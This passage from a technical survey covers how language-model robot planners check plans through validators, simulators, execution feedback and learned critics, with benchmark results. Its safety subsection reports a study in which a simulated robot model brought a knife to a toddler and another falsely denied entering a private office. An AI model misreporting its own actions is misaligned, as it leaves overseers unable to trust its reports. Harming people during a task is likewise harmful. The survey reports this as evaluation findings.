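Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues connect Boomerang to lazy search, a robot motion planning method used when testing whether a movement is possible takes a lot of computation. Lazy search initially assumes that every movement is possible, finds the shortest path, and tests only the movements on that path. If one is blocked, it records this and repeats the process with the next shortest path.

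Lazy search avoids testing movements that the robot will never use. A standard search method such as A\* tests every option at each point it explores. Even with perfect guidance, when it explores only points on the best path, it makes *kn* tests for a path of *n* movements with *k* options at each point. Lazy search with an equally accurate model makes *n* tests. With ten movements and four options, that is 10 tests instead of 40.

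In Boomerang, the language model's plan replaces the shortest path used in lazy search, and the prompt replaces the list of blocked movements. The prompt is less dependable than the list, which keeps lazy search from proposing any movement already found to be blocked. Boomerang often repeated failed plans on long problems.

The paper also gives a mathematical limit on the number of invalid actions Boomerang will test. For *S* states, *A* actions, plans of up to *τ* steps and *T* rounds, the expected number grows no faster than

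*τ*√(*SAT* log(*SAT*)).

This assumes that the language model chooses plans as an ideal statistical learner would, which the authors only conjecture. The limit is also too loose to explain the results. A plan of *τ* steps contains at most *τ* invalid actions, so *T* rounds produce at most *τT*. Ignoring constants, the limit is stricter than this only when *T* is greater than *SA* log(*SAT*). Blocksworld with five blocks has 866 states and 50 actions, so that would take well over 43,000 rounds, whereas Boomerang used about six. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

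#### When a whole plan is the wrong unit

An experiment with robot skills seems to contradict the Blocksworld result. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) multiplied learned estimates of each skill's chance of success to estimate the chance that a whole plan would work. Multiplying matters because an easy action can make a later one hard. Suppose a robot has to pick up a hook and use it to pull a box closer. One grip has a 99% chance of lifting the hook but leaves only a 20% chance of pulling the box. Another has a 90% chance of each. A method that checks only the next action would choose the first grip, although the second is about four times as likely to complete the task. In the experiment, two methods of this kind completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals in long tasks, but no more than 20% of the tasks.

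Lin and colleagues compared two planners that both took these dependencies into account. One asked the language model for several complete plans and tested them all. The other built a plan one skill at a time, testing several candidates for each position. The whole-plan version did as well or slightly better when the scene description had enough information to work out the right skills. In three other tasks, the description left out that some boxes could be reached only with the hook. The whole-plan version failed to find a plan 80% of the time in those tasks. It solved one of them 10% of the time and never solved the other two, while the step-by-step version succeeded 40% to 60% of the time.

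The whole-plan version requested plans only once and received no feedback on why they failed. Boomerang received an error message after each attempt, which could have indicated that a box was out of reach. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Whole plans work well when the model can nearly solve the problem from its prompt or can use error messages to correct its mistakes. Text2Motion first tries complete plans. If they all fail, it adds a single tested skill and tries complete plans again from there. It solved 82% of the tasks, and nearly all its successes on the three difficult ones used both complete plans and single skills.

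### A simulator for Claude Haiku 4.5

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step checking with a newer model. Their program, PyPDDLEngine, lets a language model list the possible actions, carry one out, look at the new state, review its past actions, return to the start or validate a complete plan. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, access to the program and three minutes for each of 102 Blocksworld problems.

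| Method | Solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, with retries | 65 | 44,705 |
| One action at a time in the simulator | 68 | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward | 87 | – |

The whole-plan method also checked each plan, using a validator. If a plan failed, the model started again without being given the reason, and it typically made 15 attempts on the problems it failed to solve. The experiment therefore compares a simulator with repeated sampling, not with unchecked planning. The simulator method used 14.4 million more tokens in total and solved three more problems, which is 4.8 million extra tokens per additional problem solved.

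With the simulator, the model stopped early on six problems because it classified them as unsolvable. The whole-plan method solved four of these, so those four were misclassified.

Göbel and colleagues argue that the feedback was too weak to help much. The simulator confirms that an action is allowed but does not show whether it brings the goal any closer, so the model has to judge its own progress. In programming, by contrast, they note that a failed test shows what is wrong. The four mistaken exits and ReAct's loops fit this explanation. But the paper goes too far in calling the feedback self-generated, because the simulator computes each new state and reports when the plan reaches the goal, regardless of the model's opinion.

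The time limit may also have played a part. The longest plan the paper describes from the simulator had 186 actions and took between 108 and 136 seconds, so there was little time to start again on a long problem. With the simulator, 28 problems ended in a timeout. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which would test their explanation directly. It would also be useful to compare Boomerang's method, in which the model writes whole plans and receives the error messages, because neither version in this experiment did that.

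Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so the difference between 65 and 68 could easily be chance. The whole-plan method solved at least four problems that the simulator version did not, so the simulator version, which finished three ahead, must have solved at least seven that the whole-plan method did not. If the methods were equally good and each of those 11 problems were a coin toss, one or the other would lead by three or more about 55% of the time, and more often if they disagreed on more than 11 problems. The experiment is good evidence that the simulator was expensive, but it provides almost no evidence that the simulator helped.

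### When a valid plan fails in the world

Even a sound verifier can approve a plan that fails, because its model of the room may be wrong. Mandi and colleagues used RoCo on a real robot that sorted blocks with a person. 17 of 20 runs succeeded when the person corrected errors in the robot's description of the scene and in its replies, compared with 13 when the person didn't. Failures were mainly caused by the vision system misidentifying blocks, which meant that all five checks used a wrong description.

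A physics engine does not remove this problem, but it can prevent failures that simpler checks would miss. In *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a simulated copy of a table, usually from a single image with depth measurements. GPT-4o proposed several plans, the physics engine ran them action by action, and GPT-4o compared images from before and after each action. In one task, the simulation showed that opening a microwave door would knock a tennis ball off the table, so the new plan moved the ball first.

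Over eight tasks with ten trials each, the real robot succeeded in 88.8% of trials when plans were first tested in simulation. The best planner without simulation or feedback succeeded in 38.8%. Another version tried its plans on the real robot and, after a failure, received a recovery plan written by a person whenever one existed. It succeeded in 66.3%. One reason for the difference is that some mistakes are permanent. If the robot put an apple into a pen holder before moving the holder, it could no longer grip the holder or take the apple out. In the simulation, it could make that mistake and start again.

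Success depended heavily on the quality of the simulation. When Xu and colleagues replaced the physics engine with a video-generation model, the success rate fell to 21.3%. In one case, the video showed a pen going into a holder even though an apple was blocking the opening.

Simulating many plans is slow because the number of possible branches grows exponentially with the plan's length. Running branches in parallel roughly halved the time on the longest task.

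Nine trials with the physics engine still failed. In four, the arm moved inaccurately or touched something in a way the simulation had not predicted. In four others, faulty depth measurements put an object in the wrong place. In the last, the simulated pen came to rest against the gripper, so the system accepted a plan that would have tipped over the real holder.

#### Simulating several possible worlds

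A camera can show where a pen holder is, but not how heavy or slippery it is. *VPTwin* (2026) argues that no one can reliably work out such properties from images alone, so a checker should not treat a single simulation as the truth. Its method runs several simulations with different physical properties. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) does the same with four sets of values for each object's mass, friction, bounciness and damping.

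Suppose an object would fall over under 30% of the plausible values. A single simulation with randomly chosen values misses the danger 70% of the time. If the checker runs four and rejects the plan when any of them fails, it misses the danger only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. But running four takes four times as many queries, and the checker then rejects the plan 76% of the time even if the real object would have stayed upright. The extra simulations are worthwhile for a glass but probably not for a sponge, and they help only if the real values lie within the range they cover.

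Engineers can also try to make the simulation match the room more closely. In *D-World* (2026), an AI agent writes the simulation as a program, renders it from each camera's position and compares the result with the real images. A physics check finds impossible arrangements, such as objects that overlap or hang in the air. The agent also lists a range for each quantity it is unsure of and can ask the robot for another view. *Verify2Act* (2026) instead adjusts the checker's input. The checker was trained on simulated images, so the system fits simulated blocks to each camera image and gives the checker a picture of those blocks. If the fit is off by more than 2.5 pixels, the checker uses the camera image.

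#### Changes after the check

Even an accurate simulation goes out of date. The probabilistic system updates its estimates of object positions only every two to three seconds, which accounts for most of the delay between the room and its simulated copy. Actions can also have effects that the check did not cover. When Siburian and colleagues ran their verified plans on two real arms, the most common failure was that slicing moved the food to where the arms could not pick it up. Vegetable slices were also slippery and easy to squash. The motion planner had treated slicing as a single step with a fixed start and end position, so it could not predict either problem. The system therefore replans the later movements after each cut if the food has moved.

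Xu and colleagues tested this kind of correction. In one of their tasks, a person interfered during the run so that the robot could no longer grasp its target tennis ball, although another ball was available. With the physics engine but no replanning on the real robot, all ten trials failed. When the robot could check the camera image after each action and replan, all ten succeeded.

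## Acting, observing and replanning

A robot can also find out whether a step works by trying it. This needs no simulated copy of the room, and the result reflects any changes in the room since the planner wrote the plan. A program describes the outcome of each action in text and adds the description to the planner's prompt.

### Four designs from 2022

Four systems from 2022 show the main choices in building such a loop. *Inner Monologue*, by Huang, Xia and colleagues, has the planner choose one skill at a time and adds reports on the scene to its prompt after each. *ReAct* also takes one action per call to the model, but lets the model write a thought before it acts. LLM-Planner, by Song and colleagues, and CAPE, by Raman and colleagues, prompt the planner for a correction only when something goes wrong.

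| System | What the planner receives | When it replans |
|---|---|---|
| Inner Monologue | Whether the last skill succeeded, which objects are visible, and sometimes a person's answer to a question | After every skill |
| ReAct | The environment's reply to the last action | Before every action |
| LLM-Planner | The objects seen so far and the subgoals completed | When an action fails or a subgoal takes too long |
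| CAPE | The failed action and the precondition it violated | When a precondition is unmet |

In the kitchen example, Inner Monologue would report that putting the apple in the fridge had failed. With ReAct, a text game might reply only "Nothing happens." LLM-Planner would list the fridge among the objects seen, without mentioning its door. CAPE would report that the action failed because the fridge is closed, and the planner would add a step to open it. CAPE would then report that this step failed because the gripper is full. Raman and colleagues' robot, a four-legged Spot with one arm, had the same problem when its task was to prepare for a run. It couldn't pick up an energy drink because it was holding a cap, so the planner had it walk to the door and leave the cap there.

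All four studies used language models older than GPT-4, so their success rates are out of date. The comparisons within each study still show how much the feedback helped.

#### Inner Monologue

Huang and colleagues tested a real robot arm that stacked blocks and sorted fruit from bottles, with ten runs per task. They added random errors to its movements so that it would sometimes fail. An open-loop version, which listed the objects once at the start, succeeded in 20% of runs. Compared with that version, updating the list after every step raised the success rate to 45%, reporting only whether each step had worked raised it to 40%, and using both raised it to 90%. The updated list added objects that had been out of sight at the start, and the reports led the planner to retry failed grasps.

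Inner Monologue also reports tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. SayCan, which gives its language model no feedback on what happened, succeeded in 30.8% of runs. Adding a success signal raised this to 48.7%, and adding a list of objects as well raised it to 60.4%. The difference was largest when people deliberately interfered. SayCan then failed every drawer task, while the versions with feedback completed 44.4%. But a person supplied the list of objects, so the result shows the value of accurate feedback, which a camera might not have provided.

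Feedback helped less with tasks that were hard for the arm itself. In simulation, reports on progress raised the success rate for putting blocks in matching bowls from 56% to 82%, but raised it only from 4% to 26% for stacking all the blocks.

#### ReAct

ReAct's best-known result measures the value of having the model write out its thoughts. On 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, Google's PaLM model solved 71% with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. Without written thoughts, it solved 45% at best. Both versions received the game's replies to their actions, so the gap doesn't show how much those replies helped.

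The study's question-answering tests come closer to measuring the value of outside information. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct, which could search Wikipedia, and 50 from a model that reasoned without it. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the second model's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of the second model's. These errors included loops in which ReAct repeated its earlier thoughts and actions, as it later did in Blocksworld.

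#### LLM-Planner

Replanning helped LLM-Planner only slightly. Song and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3 on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. In unfamiliar rooms, replanning raised the success rate from 11.6% to 13.4% when the robot received only the goal, and from 15.8% to 16.4% when it also received step-by-step instructions.

One reason is that many failures had little to do with the plan. On a separate set of unfamiliar rooms, between 47% and 68% of the plans matched the correct one, yet the robot completed only 15% of the tasks. Replanning helps little when the robot can't find or grip an object. The feedback was also limited. From a list of objects, the model can infer that a potato might be in the fridge, as in one of the paper's examples, but it can't tell why an action failed.

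#### CAPE

Raman and colleagues varied how much information the planner received about each failure. They used 100 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and six tasks in two real scenes with the Spot robot. Human raters judged whether each plan in a sample accomplished its task, counting only the steps before the plan got stuck.

| Feedback after a failed action | Correct, VirtualHome | Corrections per plan, VirtualHome | Correct, Spot |
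|---|---|---|---|
| None, open loop | 38.2% | – | 16.7% |
| None, but other actions tried | 38.9% | 7.67 | 13.3% |
| "Task failed" | 41.1% | 1.08 | 18.3% |
| The action that failed | 42.2% | 0.93 | 20.0% |
| The action and the violated precondition | 42.6% | 0.72 | 31.7% |
| The same, with three worked examples | 47.0% | 0.89 | 45.0% |

Naming the precondition made little difference to correctness in VirtualHome, but it reduced the number of corrections. It seemed to help more on Spot, though 12 combinations of task and scene are too few to be sure. Trying other actions without feedback took many more corrections and brought almost no improvement.

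With the precondition and examples, 98.6% of the VirtualHome plans could run to the end, but raters considered fewer than half of them correct. Repairing each blocked step doesn't ensure the plan reaches the goal. CAPE also assumes that someone has written down every skill's preconditions and that the robot carries out each skill perfectly. It could therefore report that the gripper is full, but not that the apple has slipped out.

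### Learning from a failed attempt

Unlike the four designs, which use feedback to repair the current attempt, Reflexion uses it to improve the next one. After a ReAct run fails, the language model writes a short lesson, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with up to three recent lessons in its prompt.

In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1, but took the mug to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. That wasn't the problem, but the reflection also included the lamp's location, and the second attempt succeeded. A reflection can evidently help even if it gives the wrong reason for the failure.

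With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. The biggest improvement came on the second attempt. A comparison agent had the same resets and retries but wrote no lessons. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower, so extra attempts alone don't account for the gain.

Some of the gain may come from the agent remembering where things are. The reset puts every object back, so a note about the lamp's location stays true, and the agent can spread a search of many drawers over several attempts. In a real kitchen, a person would have to restore the room after each failure, and the lamp might be somewhere else the next day. Reflexion also didn't help in WebShop, an online shopping test, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

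#### When the success signal is wrong or missing

Reflexion depends on knowing whether an attempt failed. Shinn and colleagues' programming experiments are the clearest check of this, because the agent wrote its own tests for its programs and some of those tests were wrong.

Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on one set of Python problems from 80% to 91%. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's tests on that set were incorrect. On another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were incorrect, so the agent stopped too early on those problems and the score fell from 80% to 77%.

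GPT-4 solved 60% of 50 hard Rust programming problems on its first attempt and 68% with Reflexion, which combines tests with written reflections. Without the tests it solved only 52%, because it had no way to check whether a program was already correct and made harmful changes. With tests but no written reflections, it stayed at 60%. In this experiment, the agent improved only when it had both a signal that something was wrong and an explanation of what to change.

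A robot's success detector can make the same two kinds of error. It can miss a successful grasp, so that the robot tries again unnecessarily, or report a grasp that didn't happen, so that the planner sends the robot to the fridge with an empty gripper. Huang and colleagues saw both kinds of error, and in some runs the planner ignored correct feedback and chose objects that weren't there.

#### Reflecting before every action

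*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) has the model reflect during the attempt. Before each action, the model writes down its current situation in relation to the goal, whereas in ReAct it thinks about what to do next. This requires no reset or separate success signal, and no more calls per action than ReAct.

In one example, an agent looking for a bar of soap picked up a soap bottle from a cabinet by mistake and put it back. With ReAct, it tried to return to the same cabinet and got stuck in a loop. When it reflected on its state and goal, it searched elsewhere and succeeded. These are the success rates on the 134 ALFWorld tasks:

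| Model | No written thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

Kim and colleagues suggest that the content of the thought matters because the model relies on it heavily. Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability over several possible actions when it had no thought, but strongly favoured one action after a ReAct thought, even when the thought was wrong. Each model they examined failed some tasks with ReAct that it had solved without thoughts.

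ReAct had found nearly the opposite in 2022. Limiting PaLM's thoughts to the state of the environment and what remained to be done lowered its best score from 71% to 53%. The two studies used different models and example prompts, so it is risky to assume that one style of reflection is always better.

ReflAct reached 93.3% with one attempt per task, whereas Reflexion reached 97% using an older model and up to 12 attempts. Kim and colleagues report that ReflAct did better than ReAct with Reflexion added.

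### What only execution can reveal

A robot often discovers hidden contents, unknown weights, slips and changes made by other people only when it acts. Even then, it can't always tell why an action failed. Huang and colleagues asked a robot to put two blocks in a bowl and made the purple block too heavy to lift. The robot failed to lift it, but the planner switched to a lighter block only after receiving a hint that the purple one was too heavy. Without the hint, the planner could equally have concluded that the grasp was badly aimed, and tried again.

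A robot can also act mainly to get information. In InfoSeeker, a planning method from 2025, the language model plans actions that test its assumptions or look for changes in the environment, and then writes or revises the plan for the task.

Like any other check, an action that tests part of the plan is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves on average. Suppose that one drawer in five is locked and that the robot wastes 60 seconds if it discovers this only after fetching the object that goes inside. Trying the drawer first would save 12 seconds on average, so it is worth doing if it takes less than that, but opening every drawer in the kitchen on the way would take too long.

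Current models still depend on feedback about their movements. RoboColiseum is a simulated test in which general models control robots. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, removing the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. It also raised the average number of planning decisions from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Feedback can therefore reduce the number of calls to the model, because a planner without it uses more of them to find out what went wrong.

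Removing the history of past actions had a similar effect on a task that involved putting a block into a box. The complete system succeeded in all four layouts tested, but in only two without the history. In the other two, the robot picked up the block and then repeated the same failed attempt to place it.

### The cost of checking by acting

With ReAct or Inner Monologue, a task of 20 actions takes at least 20 calls to the language model, and the robot waits during each one. LLM-Planner made fewer calls by replanning only when needed. It averaged 7 calls per task, compared with 22 for SayCan, which has the model score the possible skills at every step.

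Delays are a problem even when calls are cheap. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long delay between commands to the models' slow reasoning and to internet speeds. In RoboColiseum, 16.7 decisions took 32.5 minutes, or nearly two minutes each, including the robot's movements. Failed attempts also add wear to the robot.

#### Mistakes that replanning cannot reverse

A robot that finds the fridge closed can put the apple down and open the door. If it drops a glass and the glass breaks, the planner can add a clean-up step but can't undo the damage. Feedback comes too late to prevent irreversible failures like this, and retrying can make them more likely.

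Suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *q* and causes permanent damage with probability *d*. Otherwise it fails harmlessly and the robot tries again. If the attempts are independent and the robot never gives up, the chance of success is

*q* / (*q* + *d*),

and the chance of damage is *d* / (*q* + *d*). With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.05, retrying raises the chance of success from 60% to 92%, but it also raises the chance of damage from 5% to 7.7%. A limit on the number of attempts reduces the damage at the cost of some successes.

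An unreliable success signal adds to the danger. If the robot fills a cup but the detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot may pour again and spill liquid on the table. Checks before execution are therefore most valuable for steps such as pouring, cutting and carrying fragile objects, while a robot can usually test whether a drawer opens by safely trying it.

### General models in control of robots in late 2026

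General-purpose models can now control a humanoid robot through many different tasks, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and then attempted the task in ten new ones. It could keep the notes and code it wrote during practice.

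The practice resembles Reflexion, except that each new scene had a different room, layout and task details. A model therefore could not succeed just by remembering where an object had been.

| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Success rates differed widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also reached its goal in every walking episode. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack over 90 episodes, and no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

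Two of the tasks set a limit on irreversible mistakes. The robot may spill at most 5% of the water when pouring it through a coffee dripper, and at most 20% when watering plants. If it spills more, the episode cannot count as a success, whatever the model does next.

#### General models and specialised controllers

In RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5 led the four general models with an overall score of 76.28%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 75.99%. 华尔街见闻 reports that they beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than Paimon, a specialised controller, at general manipulation, which included opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

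Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports more favourable results. In the company's index of robot benchmarks, general language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed for robot control. The index includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than the models in RoboColiseum. On five benchmarks, the best system now completes 43% of the tasks in at least four out of five attempts, up from 25% three months earlier. But Playground says robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

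A model's success also depends on how it controls the robot. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

#### Cost per episode and results on real robots

Closed-loop control need not take half an hour. In the system described in Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra chose the subgoals, a specialised controller carried them out, and a smaller model checked after each group of actions whether the subgoal was complete. The system succeeded in 79.1% of episodes on RoboMME, a set of manipulation tasks that require memory, and averaged 3.63 calls to Astra and 81 seconds per episode. The tasks differ from RoboColiseum's, so the times are not directly comparable.

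Playground projects that within a year, a system that finishes nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark will cost about $12 per task. This assumes that progress continues at its pace since September 2026.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a strong result from a two-armed physical robot that made no calls to a language model during its tasks. The robot ran programs that its developers had produced beforehand with Claude Opus 5.5. It attempted eight tasks 30 times each and succeeded in 92.1% of the trials. Running programs written in advance removes the wait for a model at every step, but the programs have to handle unexpected events without the model's help.

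#### Safety when a model acts

A model's answers to written questions are a poor guide to how safely it will control a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In that simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rates do not indicate how often such failures would happen in a home.

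In 62 of 100 runs of another situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. A robot's success signal should therefore come from sensors or a separate check, not only from the acting model's account.

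## Scoring actions with a learned critic before they are run

Engineers train a learned critic on records of what a robot observed, what it did and how each attempt ended. The critic needs no written rules or three-dimensional copy of the room, and it can estimate how useful an action is with very little computing. But engineers have to collect the records first, and the estimates become unreliable in situations that differ from the training data.

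### SayCan

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". Before every step, their system, SayCan, finds two numbers for each skill. The language model supplies the probability that the description is the right next line of the plan. A value function, which estimates future reward, supplies the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current state. The robot then carries out the skill with the highest product:

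score = *p*(skill is useful | instruction) × *p*(skill succeeds | current state).

Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" a probability of 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If their chances of success are 5% and 90%, multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple.

The reward is 1 if a skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a value function, which estimates expected reward, can serve as the probability that the skill will succeed.

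On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67% when the system used only the language model's scores. The gap was widest, 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the current state, such as whether the robot was already holding a can. The robot completed 74% of all the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates.

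Only the estimates for picking things up came from a trained network. The system scored navigation by distance and always assigned a 100% chance of success to putting an object down, because the language model rarely suggested it at the wrong time. In the apple example, a closed fridge door would therefore not have lowered the last step's score. The trained values also needed adjusting by hand, so the system treated 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain.

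Training SayCan's value functions took 16 of Google's AI chips about 100 hours, plus thousands of processors to run simulated episodes. The method is also hard to extend because it needs a success estimate for every skill. *LogicGuard* (2025) tested SayCan in the game Minecraft with a hand-written success estimate, but left SayCan out of a household benchmark on the grounds that such estimates do not scale to a large and varied set of actions.

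SayCan also evaluates actions only from the current state, so it can choose a grip that works now but makes the next action harder, as in Text2Motion's hook example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the state each skill would start from and estimates the skill's chance of success from that state.

### How ReAd scores an action

SayCan estimates whether a skill will work, whereas ReAd (Reinforced Advantage feedback) estimates how much an action helps finish the whole task. Zhang and colleagues developed ReAd for teams of robots.

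#### Collecting episodes and fitting Q

For the robot-arm tasks, a language model plans in a simulator and receives feedback when its plans fail. At each step, the program stores the state, the robots' joint action and the reward. In a sweeping task, for example, the robots earn a reward of 1 for sweeping up a cube of the right colour. The researchers also start some episodes from states the planner would not normally reach, to train the critic on a wider range of situations.

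For every stored action, the program adds up the rewards from that point on:

*R* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor *γ* is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A network *Q* learns to predict *R* from the state *s* and action *a* by minimising the squared error (*R* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))². *Q*(*s*, *a*) is therefore the expected future reward if the robots take action *a* and then continue as the planner usually would.

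The critic is small. BERT, an existing language model, turns the descriptions of the robots and their actions into numbers, and a network with one hidden layer combines these numbers with variables from the simulator. On a real robot, sensors would have to supply those variables.

#### Comparing an action with the planner's average

*Q* alone does not show whether an action is good, because a value of 0.75 might be excellent early in a task and poor near the end. ReAd therefore compares it with *V*(*s*), the expected future reward if the planner continues as usual from state *s*. The difference is the advantage:

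*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Zhang and colleagues avoid training a separate network for *V* by using the value of waiting. If all the robots wait, they assume, the state stays the same and there is no reward. The only loss is one step of delay, so *Q*(*s*, wait) = *γV*(*s*). Substituting this gives

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, wait)/*γ*.

With *γ* = 0.95 and *Q*(*s*, wait) = 0.57, *V* is 0.60. An action with *Q* = 0.75 has an advantage of +0.15, so it passes a threshold of zero. An action with *Q* = 0.50 has an advantage of −0.10, so the program sends it back to the planner. An action with *Q* = 0.58 would also fail, even though it is better than waiting, because it is worse than the planner's average action.

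#### One score for each robot

One version of the method, ReAd-J, scores the robots' joint action. If the score is low, the planner can't tell which robot's action to change. The other version, ReAd-S, plans for one robot at a time and scores each action separately. Let *Q*₁…ᵢ be the expected future reward once the first *i* robots have chosen their actions, averaged over what the remaining robots usually do. Robot *i*'s advantage is

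*A*ᵢ = *Q*₁…ᵢ − *Q*₁…ᵢ₋₁,

where the starting value, before any robot has chosen, is *V*. The intermediate values cancel when the scores are added, so the robots' advantages sum to the joint advantage.

Suppose *V* starts at 0.60, rises to 0.70 after the first robot's choice and falls to 0.62 after the second's. The robots' advantages are +0.10 and −0.08, which add up to a joint advantage of +0.02. With a threshold of zero, ReAd-J would accept the plan, but ReAd-S would send back the second robot's action.

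A learned critic can reject an action that is possible but unhelpful. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with a dustpan was moving to a yellow cube, and the language model's plan had a robot with a broom wait. The critic scored this action −3.22. The model's next proposal, moving the robot with the broom to the same cube, scored +0.64. A validator would have accepted the original action, because waiting is always possible.

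The critic's feedback is less informative when an action is impossible. In one example, the language model instructed a robot to move to the trash bin, although the robot's rules allowed it to move only to cubes. The critic scored this action −0.67, and the program prompted the model to raise the score above zero, whereas a validator could have reported which rule the action broke.

#### The threshold and advantage-weighted regression

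The planner's prompt includes the scores of its earlier proposals and an instruction to choose the action with the highest advantage. If the new action scores below the threshold, the planner has to try again, up to 15 times per step in most tasks. The threshold halves with each retry, so a strict one relaxes towards zero.

The justification comes from advantage-weighted regression, a method for improving a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The method looks for the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays close to the original policy *μ*. The solution is

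*π*\*(*a*|*s*) = *μ*(*a*|*s*) exp(*A*(*s*, *a*)/*β*) / *Z*(*s*).

Here *β* controls how far the new policy may move from the old one, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the planner chooses the action with advantage +0.15 in 40% of cases and the one with advantage −0.10 in 60%. With *β* = 0.1, the formula raises the better action's probability to 89%.

Applying these weights requires the model's probabilities, which commercial models may not provide, so ReAd instead rejects actions below the threshold. This filter keeps every action above the threshold, whereas the formula would choose only the action with the largest advantage as *β* approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the filter as the formula's limit.

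The filter has a better justification of its own. If *J* is a policy's expected total reward, then

*J*(*π*) − *J*(*μ*) = E[*A*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *γA*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ*²*A*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …],

where the new policy *π* chooses the actions and *A* is measured against the old policy. If every action has a positive advantage, the sum is positive and the new policy is better. But this holds only for true advantages, and ReAd has to rely on the critic's estimates.

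### Tests with GPT-4-Turbo

Zhang and colleagues tested ReAd with GPT-4-Turbo on harder versions of three RoCo tasks, with ten runs per task and a limit of 15 steps. On the third of four sandwich recipes, ReAd-S averaged 22.1 LLM calls and 8.9 environment steps and succeeded in every run, while RoCo averaged 33.7 calls and 11.5 steps and succeeded in 80% of runs.

The strongest competitor on this recipe was Central Plan, not RoCo. Central Plan, a single planner that controlled both robots and received feedback from the simulator, also succeeded every time. It used 10.2 calls and 8.0 steps, the fewest possible. The critic therefore wasn't necessary for this recipe, although Central Plan did badly on many of the other tasks.

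The table gives averages over all nine sweeping and sandwich tasks. ReAd-S and RoCo plan for one robot at a time, while the other methods plan for all robots together. MindAgent is another system for coordinating several agents.

| Method | Success | LLM calls | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAd-S | 97% | 19.8 | 8.7 |
| RoCo | 82% | 29.5 | 10.3 |
| ReAd-J | 98% | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| ReAct | 81% | 10.3 | 9.4 |
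| Reflexion | 79% | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| MindAgent | 80% | 10.1 | 9.2 |
| Central Plan | 64% | 18.9 | 10.4 |

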